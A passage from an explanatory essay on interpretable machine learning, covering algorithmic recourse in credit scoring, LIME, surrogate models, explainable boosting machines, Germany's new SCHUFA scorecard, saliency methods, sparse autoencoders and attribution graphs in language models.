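A change that an applicant can make may not improve her ability to repay, as with the higher credit limit in Lipton's example. She could meet the counterfactual "utilisation below 50 per cent" by raising her limit or by paying off debt. The lender could recommend only repayment, but the model would approve her either way. The problem is that the model learned how people with low utilisation behaved, not what happens when someone lowers it to get a loan.

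Non-monotonic models cause another problem. In the invented model described earlier, where risk is lowest at 30 per cent utilisation and equal at 0 and 60, a borrower refused at 60 might learn that reducing her utilisation to 45 would be enough for approval. If she then pays off everything, her predicted risk will be the same as when she was refused.

### Side effects of acting

Most programs for finding counterfactuals assume that each feature can be changed without affecting the others. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue that these programs should instead look for actions and account for all of their effects.

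Suppose a model subtracts 0.02 from the log-odds for every $1,000 of income and 0.1 for every $1,000 of savings, and a borrower needs to lower hers by 0.4. In an ordinary counterfactual, only her income changes, so she needs another $20,000 a year. But if she saves a fifth of any extra income, each additional $1,000 lowers her log-odds by 0.02 directly and by another 0.02 through her savings, so she needs only $10,000.

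Side effects can also cancel out the benefit. If she pays $3,000 off her cards from her savings, the loss of savings raises her log-odds by 0.3. An explanation that covers only utilisation would leave out this increase.

To calculate such effects, the lender needs a causal model of its customers' finances, including how much of a raise this person would save. Lenders rarely have such a model, and errors in it would lead to bad advice. When the causes are uncertain, it would be safer for the applicant to describe a plan and the lender to score her record with all the resulting changes than for the lender to give her a precise target as if nothing else would change. Neither approach covers effects outside the loan, such as the pension contributions she stops making to pay off her cards.

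### When the model changes first

Lowering utilisation can take months, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. The refused applicant's log-odds would be −1.1 after the change, only 0.1 below the cut-off. Suppose defaults rise during the year and the new model's constant is −1.85 instead of −2.0. Her log-odds are then −0.95, which is above the cut-off, so the lender refuses her again even though she did what it recommended.

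One remedy is to look for changes that would reverse the decision under many models at once. *ElliCE* (2026) uses the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that fit the data almost equally well. It approximates this set by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of the model's parameters, and looks for a change that would reverse the decision for every model in the ellipsoid. This protects people against arbitrary differences between good models, but it protects them less when the economy changes, because the next model may then lie outside the set that fitted the old data.

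Requiring robustness also makes recourse harder to obtain. If the lender recommended only changes that brought the applicant's log-odds to −1.2 or lower, lowering her utilisation would no longer qualify, and she would have no recourse. In other cases, the safer target is only harder to reach. The lender could spare borrowers this burden by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, whatever the new model's result.

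### Building models that leave a way back

Robust advice does not help people who have no small enough change that would reverse the decision. Hossain and colleagues measured how common this is in ordinary XGBoost and LightGBM models. They limited each refused person's total change, in most cases to 10 or 20 percentile points across all the features that could change. A search found a change within the limit that would reverse the decision for 9 to 73 per cent of refused people, depending on the dataset, the model and the limit.

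Their method, CERBO, considers recourse during training. For each past applicant, it tracks a range of changes the applicant could realistically make and the worst score any of them could produce. If even that score would pass, the applicant is guaranteed to have recourse. After each new tree, CERBO compares the share of refused applicants with this guarantee to a target chosen by the lender, then adjusts the weight of recourse in the next tree.

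On credit data from the company FICO, with a budget of 10 percentile points, XGBoost predicted correctly for 72.8 per cent of people, and the search found recourse for 9 per cent of those it refused. CERBO predicted correctly for 71.9 per cent and offered recourse to 91 per cent of those it refused. RABIT, which Kanamori and colleagues published in 2025, also trains boosted trees for recourse, but its user can set only a weight, not a target. In simulated deployments on six datasets with two budgets each, CERBO could guarantee recourse to 70 per cent of refused people in 11 of the 12 settings, and RABIT could do so in 2.

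The guarantee comes from testing the finished models on a separate sample, and it allows a 10 per cent chance of falling short. With the heuristic search used to verify recourse, CERBO fell short in 0.4 per cent of 41,674 simulations. But the guarantee applies only if future applicants come from the same population and the model stays the same, so the lender would have to repeat the test after retraining.

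The accuracy figures also come from people who had not acted on any advice, and accuracy could fall if many borrowers improved their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Making recourse easy is therefore safest for features such as outstanding debt, where the change that improves the score also helps the borrower repay.

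## Replacing a complex model with a simpler one

CERBO changes how a lender trains a boosted model, but the finished model still has too many trees for anyone to read. A lender can also use a second model that is simple enough to read. It can use this model as a surrogate, only to explain the complex one, or use it to make the decisions instead.

### Imitating the model near one case

A complex model may behave simply near one case, even if no simple formula describes it everywhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) builds on this idea with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small linear model around the case.

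LIME first describes the case as a set of pieces that a person would recognise and a computer can switch off. For a text, the pieces are its words. For a photograph, they are patches of similar pixels, which the computer turns grey. The program creates thousands of variations by switching off random selections of pieces, and runs the complex model on each one. Every variation z gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The program then looks for the linear model g that minimises

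sum over all z of weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the complex model's output. To keep the explanation short, g may use only a fixed number of pieces. LIME never needs to see inside f, so it works for any model that it can query.

The credit model has only two pieces, the missed payment (M) and high utilisation (U), so LIME could try all four cases. With equal weights, the best linear fit to the log-odds is −2.6 + 1.4M + 1.3U. For the refused applicant, who has both problems, the fit gives 0.10, while the model gives 0.0. The fit is also off by 0.1 in each of the other three cases. No linear formula can get all four errors below 0.1, because a missed payment adds 1.6 when utilisation is low and only 1.2 when it is high.

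The slopes change if the cases get different weights.

| Weights of the four cases | Slope for M | Slope for U | Prediction for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Halved for each difference from her | 1.33 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
| Divided by ten for each difference from her | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| In proportion to real applicants | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.08 |

As the neighbourhood narrows, the slopes approach 1.2 and 1.1, the exact effects of removing each of her problems alone. If the program instead weights the cases by how common they are, utilisation becomes the larger reason, because most applicants have no missed payments and, among them, high utilisation adds 1.5. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison cases can reverse the order of the reasons.

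A neighbourhood can be too narrow. If it contains none of the trees' thresholds, the output never changes and every slope is zero, the same problem gradient descent has with trees.

The choice of scale also affects the direction of the error. Ribeiro and colleagues fit probabilities instead of log-odds. On that scale, the two problems together add more than the sum of their separate effects, so the equally weighted fit predicts 48 per cent for the refused applicant, which is slightly too low instead of slightly too high.

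With many features, LIME can test only a tiny sample of the possible variations, so two runs may produce different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting these linear models. A lender could at least repeat the procedure with new samples and several kernel widths, and withhold any ranking that changes between runs.

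### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could reveal a faulty model. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. As intended, the classifier learned to distinguish the animals by the snow.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the husky-wolf classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. The other two were a husky on snow, which the classifier labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards each label, and answered the same questions again.

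| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study became a well-known argument for explanations, but it is small and its design favours LIME. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students may have changed their minds only because they looked again. The model's fault was also one that highlighting patches of an image can reveal. As Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is not limited to particular patches.

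LIME also helped reveal a fault that the researchers had not planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism classified 94 per cent of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent.

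### Imitating the whole model

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex model across all its inputs. An analyst runs the complex model on many cases, records its outputs, and fits a small decision tree to those outputs rather than to the real outcomes. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik published such a method for extracting trees from neural networks. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate and the original agree.

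A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be seriously wrong. In the credit model, a tree that splits only on whether the applicant has missed a payment agrees with the lender's decision for 95 per cent of applicants. The other 5 per cent have a missed payment and low utilisation, and the lender approves them while the surrogate refuses them. They make up a quarter of everyone the surrogate refuses. The surrogate and the lender agree on the refused applicant, but even there the surrogate's explanation leaves out her utilisation, which she could lower to get the loan.

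Rudin uses a similar figure to argue against surrogates. If an explanation agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and people who cannot tell which cases are wrong have no reason to trust it. Developers must also check two models for faults instead of one.

Adding a question about utilisation to the tree would make it match every decision. The lender could then use the tree and discard the boosted model, at least if it needs only decisions and not probabilities. Rudin's argument that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere therefore implies that the lender should use a readable model if it imitates the complex one well enough to explain it.

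A lender can protect itself in part by running both models on each applicant and using the surrogate's explanation only where they agree. This catches the 5 per cent of cases where they disagree, but the refused applicant would still get an incomplete reason. Rudin is right that the effort would usually be better spent trying to build a good readable model from the start.

### Explainable boosting machines

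One candidate for that readable model uses boosting itself. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, adds up small trees as an ordinary boosted model does, but each tree may ask about only one feature. Training goes through the features in turn, many times, and takes a small step for each. At the end, the computer adds together all the trees for a feature, and the result is a single curve that shows how many log-odds each value of that feature contributes:

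log-odds = constant + curve for feature 1 + curve for feature 2 + ...

A reader can check a prediction by looking up one number on each curve and adding them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the EBM's local explanations exact. In a purely additive model, revealing a feature also changes the output by the same amount whether it comes first or last, so its interventional Shapley value is the curve's height at the feature's value minus the curve's average height.

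However, a purely additive model can't represent interactions. The credit model has an interaction of −0.4 (1.2 minus 1.6), but an additive model has to give a missed payment the same effect at every level of utilisation. Suppose the additive model uses the equally weighted fit and the lender tightens its cut-off to −1.25. The original model scores people with only high utilisation at −1.2 and would refuse them, while the additive model would score them at −1.3 and approve them.

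EBMs deal with this by adding tables for selected pairs of features. The program searches for pairs that reduce the remaining error and fits a small table to each. With one pair, the credit model becomes

log-odds = −2.7 + 1.6M + 1.5U − 0.4MU

where MU is 1 only for applicants with both problems. This reproduces all four scores. But with a pair in the model, the effect of a single feature again depends on a convention. The same scores result from starting at 0 for someone with both problems, subtracting 1.2 for a clean payment record and 1.1 for low utilisation, and subtracting another 0.4 for someone who has both advantages. A missed payment is worth 1.6 in the first version and 1.2 in the second. The Hoeffding conditions, which make each pair's effect average to zero, are one way to settle this, and the lender should state which convention it uses.

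### The asthma rule

Additive models make mistakes easier to find and correct. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to the pneumonia records in which asthma appeared to protect patients. Asthma had its own term, so a doctor could see the error and an analyst could set the term to zero without changing any other curve.

In an ordinary boosted model, the same rule might be spread over hundreds of trees. An attribution method could reveal it, but nobody could delete it by editing one number. Even in the additive model, deleting the asthma term might not be enough. If the records also listed asthma medication, that feature could carry part of the same false pattern, and retraining the model without the asthma term could shift more of the pattern to the medication feature. The doctors would also have to examine the other curves.

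### Scorecards and sparse trees

A lender that wants something simpler than curves can use a scorecard, which adds whole-number points. Multiplying the equally weighted fit by ten gives 14 points for a missed payment and 13 for high utilisation, and the lender refuses applicants who score above 16. A scorecard with one point for each problem and a refusal at two points would make the same decisions, but it would not distinguish a person with a 23 per cent chance of default from one with a 25 per cent chance. That could matter if the lender also used the points to set interest rates.

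A good short scorecard is hard to find because the computer has to choose the features as well as the points. With p possible features, there are 2^p sets, and 12 features can be chosen from 250 in nearly 10²⁰ ways. Ordinary training methods take shortcuts. A decision tree algorithm, for example, picks the best first question without accounting for the questions that will follow, so the tree may be larger or less accurate than it needs to be.

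Vidal and Ferry review methods that search more thoroughly. One family uses integer programming, the technique OCEAN also uses, to minimise a linear model's error with a fixed limit on the number of features. By 2016, such methods could find the best sparse linear model in problems with hundreds to a few thousand features. Vidal and Ferry also report that better algorithms and hardware have together made solvers for this kind of problem between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

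Rudin's main example is a list of three rules based on age and the number of past crimes. It predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error. A judge can check the three rules by hand. Rudin thinks courts still use proprietary tools partly because nobody has found a way to make money from such a simple model.

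### How much accuracy readable models lose

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate on tables with meaningful features, and says that she has never encountered a high-stakes application that required a black box. She also argues that reading a model can improve accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and fixing those errors led to larger gains.

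Recent benchmarks support her view in the case of EBMs. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM averaged 0.9188, LightGBM 0.9174 and XGBoost 0.9168. But 16 of the datasets were artificial, and the EBM did especially well on those. The reported averages imply that on the 24 real datasets it scored about 0.908, against 0.909 for LightGBM. The two models are tied for most purposes, so the benchmark is not evidence that the EBM is better.

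*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) set a limit of 0.005 in advance for how much worse an EBM could be than each alternative, and found that it stayed within the limit every time. In one comparison, the EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, while the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, and TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

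The simplest models sometimes perform much worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal importance, on seven datasets. Logistic regression was within 0.04 of XGBoost on three of them. On the other four, it scored 0.15 to 0.62 lower, including one case where it scored 0.476 and XGBoost scored 0.942. A single decision tree was more reliable, but still scored 0.19 lower than XGBoost on one dataset.

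How much accuracy a lender loses by replacing an opaque model with a readable one depends on the readable model. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) with pairwise interactions usually loses little or no accuracy on tabular data. A linear scorecard may lose none or a great deal, and the lender can find out only by training both the scorecard and the opaque model on its own records. Since this test takes little effort, a lender that has never tried a readable model has a weak excuse for using an opaque one.

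However, an EBM can be hard to read. One trained on the 79 features of the mortality model described earlier would have 79 curves, plus tables for some of the 3,081 possible pairs. When two features are nearly identical, one curve may rise while the other falls, so neither makes sense alone. An analyst can use the curves and tables to work out any prediction exactly, but may find the whole model no easier to keep in mind than an ordinary boosted one. Only experiments can show whether people make better use of simple models.

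### Many good models, many reasons

Readable models can match complex ones because a dataset rarely has a single best model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible error, and the analyst sets that tolerance. Vidal and Ferry see the set as an opportunity because a lender can search it for a model that is also readable or fair.

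The Rashomon set can also make reasons look arbitrary. Suppose applicants default at exactly the rates in the credit model. One analyst builds a model using only missed payments, and another uses only utilisation. Their mean squared errors are 0.124 and 0.126, compared with 0.118 for the full model and 0.142 for predicting the average default rate for everyone. With a tolerance of 0.01, the full model and both single-feature models are in the Rashomon set. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 27 per cent.

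| Applicant | Missed payments only | Utilisation only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 11%, approve | 8%, approve |
| Only high utilisation | 11%, approve | 35%, refuse |
| Only a missed payment | 44%, refuse | 8%, approve |
| Both | 44%, refuse | 35%, refuse |

Both models reject the original applicant, one entirely because of her missed payment and the other entirely because of her utilisation. Each reason is faithful to its model. The models give different results for the quarter of applicants who have only one problem, so the analyst's choice of model decides whether they get a loan.

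A readable model makes this arbitrariness easier to see and discuss, but does not remove it. The lender can compare several good models before choosing one, and ask which reasons it would defend to the people it refuses. If a reason appears in every good model, the lender can be more confident that it reflects the data and not just the analyst's preferences.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

In March 2026, Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, replaced its complex scoring model with a simpler one for almost the whole adult population. It holds data on more than 68 million people. According to Mondaq, the bureau went from about 250 data attributes to 12 criteria. Consumers can calculate their score, which runs from 100 to 999, by adding up the points SCHUFA gives for each criterion.

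mobiflip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the card's point values. A record without payment defaults earns 264 points, the largest single item, while anyone with an unresolved default gets no score. Having a mortgage earns 55 points and a completed identity check earns 38. Someone with neither but full points for everything else would score 906, well inside the top class, which starts at 776. Taking out three instalment loans within a year lowers the score by up to 66 points, enough to move someone at 720 from "good" to "acceptable".

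Consumers can therefore work out for themselves what would change their score, but they can earn some of the points only by waiting. Up to 244 points depend on how long someone has had a bank account, a credit card and the same address.

SCHUFA's introduction to the new score gives no figure for how well it predicts default compared with the old scores. According to the bureau's figures, reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein*, 83 per cent of people stayed in the same class, 9 per cent moved to a better one and 8 per cent to a worse one. These figures show how often the two systems agree, not how accurately they predict default. The people who moved down may be riskier than their old scores indicated, or the new score may overstate their risk. To find out, SCHUFA would have to score the same people under both systems and compare the results with their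 later defaults.

Some consumers are still dissatisfied, even though they can add up their points. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), collects complaints from the score's first months. Some people's ratings fell although their finances hadn't changed, and they could not find out which factors were responsible. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts received 695 points, rated only "acceptable". None of the 12 criteria covers savings or income. Another consumer asked what their home had to do with their finances. The scorecard shows how much a recent move lowers a score, but not why people who have moved recently should be a greater risk. The federation selected striking cases, so its report doesn't measure how common such problems are.

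A readable score explains a lender's decision only if the lender uses it. According to SCHUFA's *are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 per cent of the companies that used its old industry scores had switched, and the rest have until the end of 2028. In September 2026, n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) covered research finding that SCHUFA also worked with "invisible" credit scores. SCHUFA denied being opaque, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported that companies could get additional credit data on request. The courts are also still deciding how much SCHUFA must disclose. n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases back to Dresden in October for a new hearing.

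### Images and text

Scorecards and EBMs need features that mean something to people, such as a missed payment. The brightness of one pixel has no such meaning. An additive model of photographs would have a separate curve for every pixel, and none would be of much use because the same pixel may belong to a dog in one picture and to the sky in the next. Words are recognisable, but their meaning depends on the words around them, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text.

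Rudin argues that developers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, though she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images than for tabular data. Most networks that already process images and language have no readable replacement of similar accuracy, so anyone who wants an explanation has to get it from the network itself.

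## Explaining neural networks from their inputs and from their inner workings

The credit model's trees split on features that people had already defined, but a neural network for photographs or text has to learn its own features during training. In an image network, early layers typically respond to edges and colours, and later ones to fur, wheels or faces. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its middle layers can represent information that isn't stated in the text, such as which language the text is written in.

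An analyst can divide a neural network's output among its inputs, as earlier methods did for trees, or examine its inner workings and try to identify the quantities it computes. Dividing the output may be enough when a lender uses a network on a table of credit records, because the inputs already have names, but it often isn't enough for photographs and text.

### Gradient maps

Gradients are of little use for trees, whose outputs change in jumps, but training a neural network depends on them. The same calculation gives a simple explanation of an image model's output f (for example, the score for "dog") by finding ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which f changes with the brightness of each pixel i. One pass back through the network produces all these rates. A picture of their sizes is called a gradient map, the most basic kind of saliency map.

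A gradient describes only a tiny change, which can be misleading. An invented network looks at two pixels, x and y, and outputs their total brightness up to a limit of 1:

f(x, y) = min(1, x + y)

Suppose x is 0.9 and y is 0.6. The total of 1.5 is well above the limit, so a slight change to either pixel has no effect and both gradients are zero. The map is blank, even though the output would fall from 1 to 0 if both pixels were black.

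### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this problem by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a reference, which this literature calls a baseline, and ends at the real input. The share of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α moves from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them.

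With a black baseline, the two pixels at step α have brightness 0.9α and 0.6α, a total of 1.5α. Both gradients are 1 until the total reaches the limit of 1, at α = 2/3, and 0 after that. Each integral is therefore 2/3. The first pixel's share is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and the second's is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The shares add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline. For a real network, the computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over tens or hundreds of steps.

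Other baselines give other answers for the same picture.

| Baseline (x′, y′) | Output at the baseline | First pixel's share | Second pixel's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both black (0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only the second pixel black (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both white (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Many programs use a baseline of all zeros, which for photographs usually means black. Any pixel that is already black gets a share of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the method cannot give any credit to a black dog's coat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions blurred images and paraphrased sentences as alternatives. A baseline of zeros also causes a problem for text, because a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a point halfway between a word's list and a list of zeros does not correspond to any word.

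The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the picture. With the black baseline, integrated gradients gives the two pixels 0.6 and 0.4, but their Shapley values are 0.65 and 0.35, because the Shapley calculation switches on one pixel at a time while integrated gradients brightens both together. The survey describes other paths, including one that passes through blurred versions of the picture. It also cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

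### The sanity checks of 2018

By 2018, researchers had proposed many ways to make saliency maps look cleaner. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

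Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Maps that multiply gradients by the input picture, including integrated gradients, also kept a visible outline of the object because the picture is part of the product.

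Later work supported some of these conclusions and weakened others. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a mathematical reason for many of the failures. In several methods that alter the backward pass, the influence of the later layers fades, so the map depends almost entirely on the early layers. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had confounded the original experiments, and used simple tasks to show that some failures might come from the task rather than the method.

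Binder and colleagues (2023) found two problems with the test. A map made of unrelated pixel values scores well because it changes completely every time. And when the upper layers are random, the strongest signals from the lower layers still tend to affect the output most, so an accurate map should change only partly. The test is still a good way to catch a map that ignores the network, but passing it is weak evidence that a map is accurate.

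Even an accurate map shows only which parts of an image affected the prediction, and a person has to guess what the network detected there. In the husky and wolf experiment, LIME's highlighted patches showed that the snow affected the prediction, but not whether the network was responding to snow or to any white background.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

To find out how a network processes its input, researchers look at its activations, the numbers that its neurons output for a given case. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that neurons typically perform several seemingly unrelated functions, which makes their activations hard to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept can't have its own neuron.

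Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept is a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. In a hypothetical network, French text pushes the two activations towards (1, 0), legal text towards (−0.5, 0.87), and cooking text towards (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three kinds of text, so a person who studied it alone would find no common theme.

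The information can still be recovered if the subjects rarely occur together. Legal text at strength 2 gives activations of (−1, 1.73). Measured along the three directions, that is −1 for French, 2 for law and −1 for cooking. If the next layer ignores negative values, it recovers the correct strengths of 2 for law and 0 for the other two. But a legal case about a restaurant, with law and cooking both at strength 1, gives activations of (−1, 0), and each of those subjects appears at only half its true strength.

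### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know the directions in advance, and a sparse autoencoder is a method for finding them. It is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations, a, as a longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to recover the original:

z = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Vz + c

Training adjusts the numbers in W, V, b and c to minimise

|a − â|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

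The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises a list with many or large entries. In the example, the autoencoder could turn (−1, 1.73) into (0, 2, 0), whose only non-zero entry is for law. Multiplying the law direction by 2 then gives back the original activations.

Researchers call the entries of the longer list features. "Learned features" is a clearer name, because nobody enters them into the model the way someone enters the features of a credit record. The analyst still has to choose λ and the length of the list. A larger λ gives shorter explanations and worse reconstructions. With a longer list, the feature for law may split into separate ones for contracts and crime, so any list is just one possible inventory of the network's concepts.

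### From a number to a label

A learned feature is at first an unlabeled number. To label it, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common. This label is an interpretation and can be wrong. It may be too narrow, for example if the most active passages all concern contracts but the feature also responds more weakly to other formal text, or it may be too broad.

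Researchers can test a learned feature's label by using it to predict the feature's activity on new text, but this only establishes a correlation. For a stronger test, they can change the feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as the label implies. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude language models that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

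Such a result shows that the feature affects the output in the direction we would expect from its label. It doesn't show that the label covers everything the feature does at ordinary strength. Setting the feature to ten times its maximum also creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, much as shuffling creates impossible borrowers.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active concepts does not show how the network got from a question to an answer. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, described a method for tracing the steps in an 18-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

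They began by building a replacement model. A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the neurons' calculations using 30 million learned features. They copied the attention layers' behaviour on each prompt from the original model instead of replacing those layers. They also added error nodes, which contain whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.

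For a given prompt, the remaining steps between learned features are linear, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes directly to the next. These contributions become the arrows of an attribution graph. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers removed the parts that contributed little and grouped related features by hand.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly produced "Austin". The graph showed a route from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model used an intermediate step and a shortcut at once.

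The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

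The changed answers are the best evidence here. The researchers warn that some agreement between the graph and the internal effects follows automatically from the way they intervene. A wrong intermediate step could therefore pass that part of the test, but changing it would be unlikely to make the model name another state's capital.

The method also revealed a case of planning. Before the model started the second line of a rhyming couplet, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active as possible endings, and changing these features changed the rhyme. The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacked features for some of the words.

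Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An attribution graph is a surrogate model built for one prompt, so Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to it. The error nodes at least show where the surrogate differs from the original, although nobody can label their contents.

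Other groups have since examined the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for models with public weights. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Also in 2025, several studies compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. The main alternative was the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to labelled examples. To detect harmful requests, for instance, the researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless prompts and finds the weights that best separate them.

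Smith and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran this comparison in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Ordinary probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from training. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features could fit the training prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. The team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

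In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets. The autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to standard methods gave no consistent improvement. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared ways to detect concepts and to steer a model's output towards them. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to subtract the average activation without it from the average activation with it. Prompting was the best way to steer. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

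These results are strong evidence against using an autoencoder when the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They are weaker evidence against using one to find something unexpected, because a probe can only detect the property it was trained on. Peng and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. But the results also weaken a hope behind the method, that the autoencoder's list contains the units a network really computes with. If it did, a handful of entries should have been enough to recognise a harmful request.

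### Words that a model is ready to use

Another approach labels activations with the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, its state, which every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the model converts this state into a score for every token it could output. The lens estimates which tokens a state in a middle layer would make more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

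To build it, the researchers calculated

J = average of ∂(final state at t′) / ∂(middle state at t)

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all later or equal positions t′. This is a gradient again, but with respect to a state inside the network instead of a pixel, and averaged over many prompts instead of calculated for one. Averaging removes effects that are specific to a single text. Multiplying a new state by J and applying the model's own final step gives a ranked list of words, so nobody has to write labels.

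In one prompt, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared near the top of the list in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the state's "spider" component with an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged, the output changed from 8 to 6.

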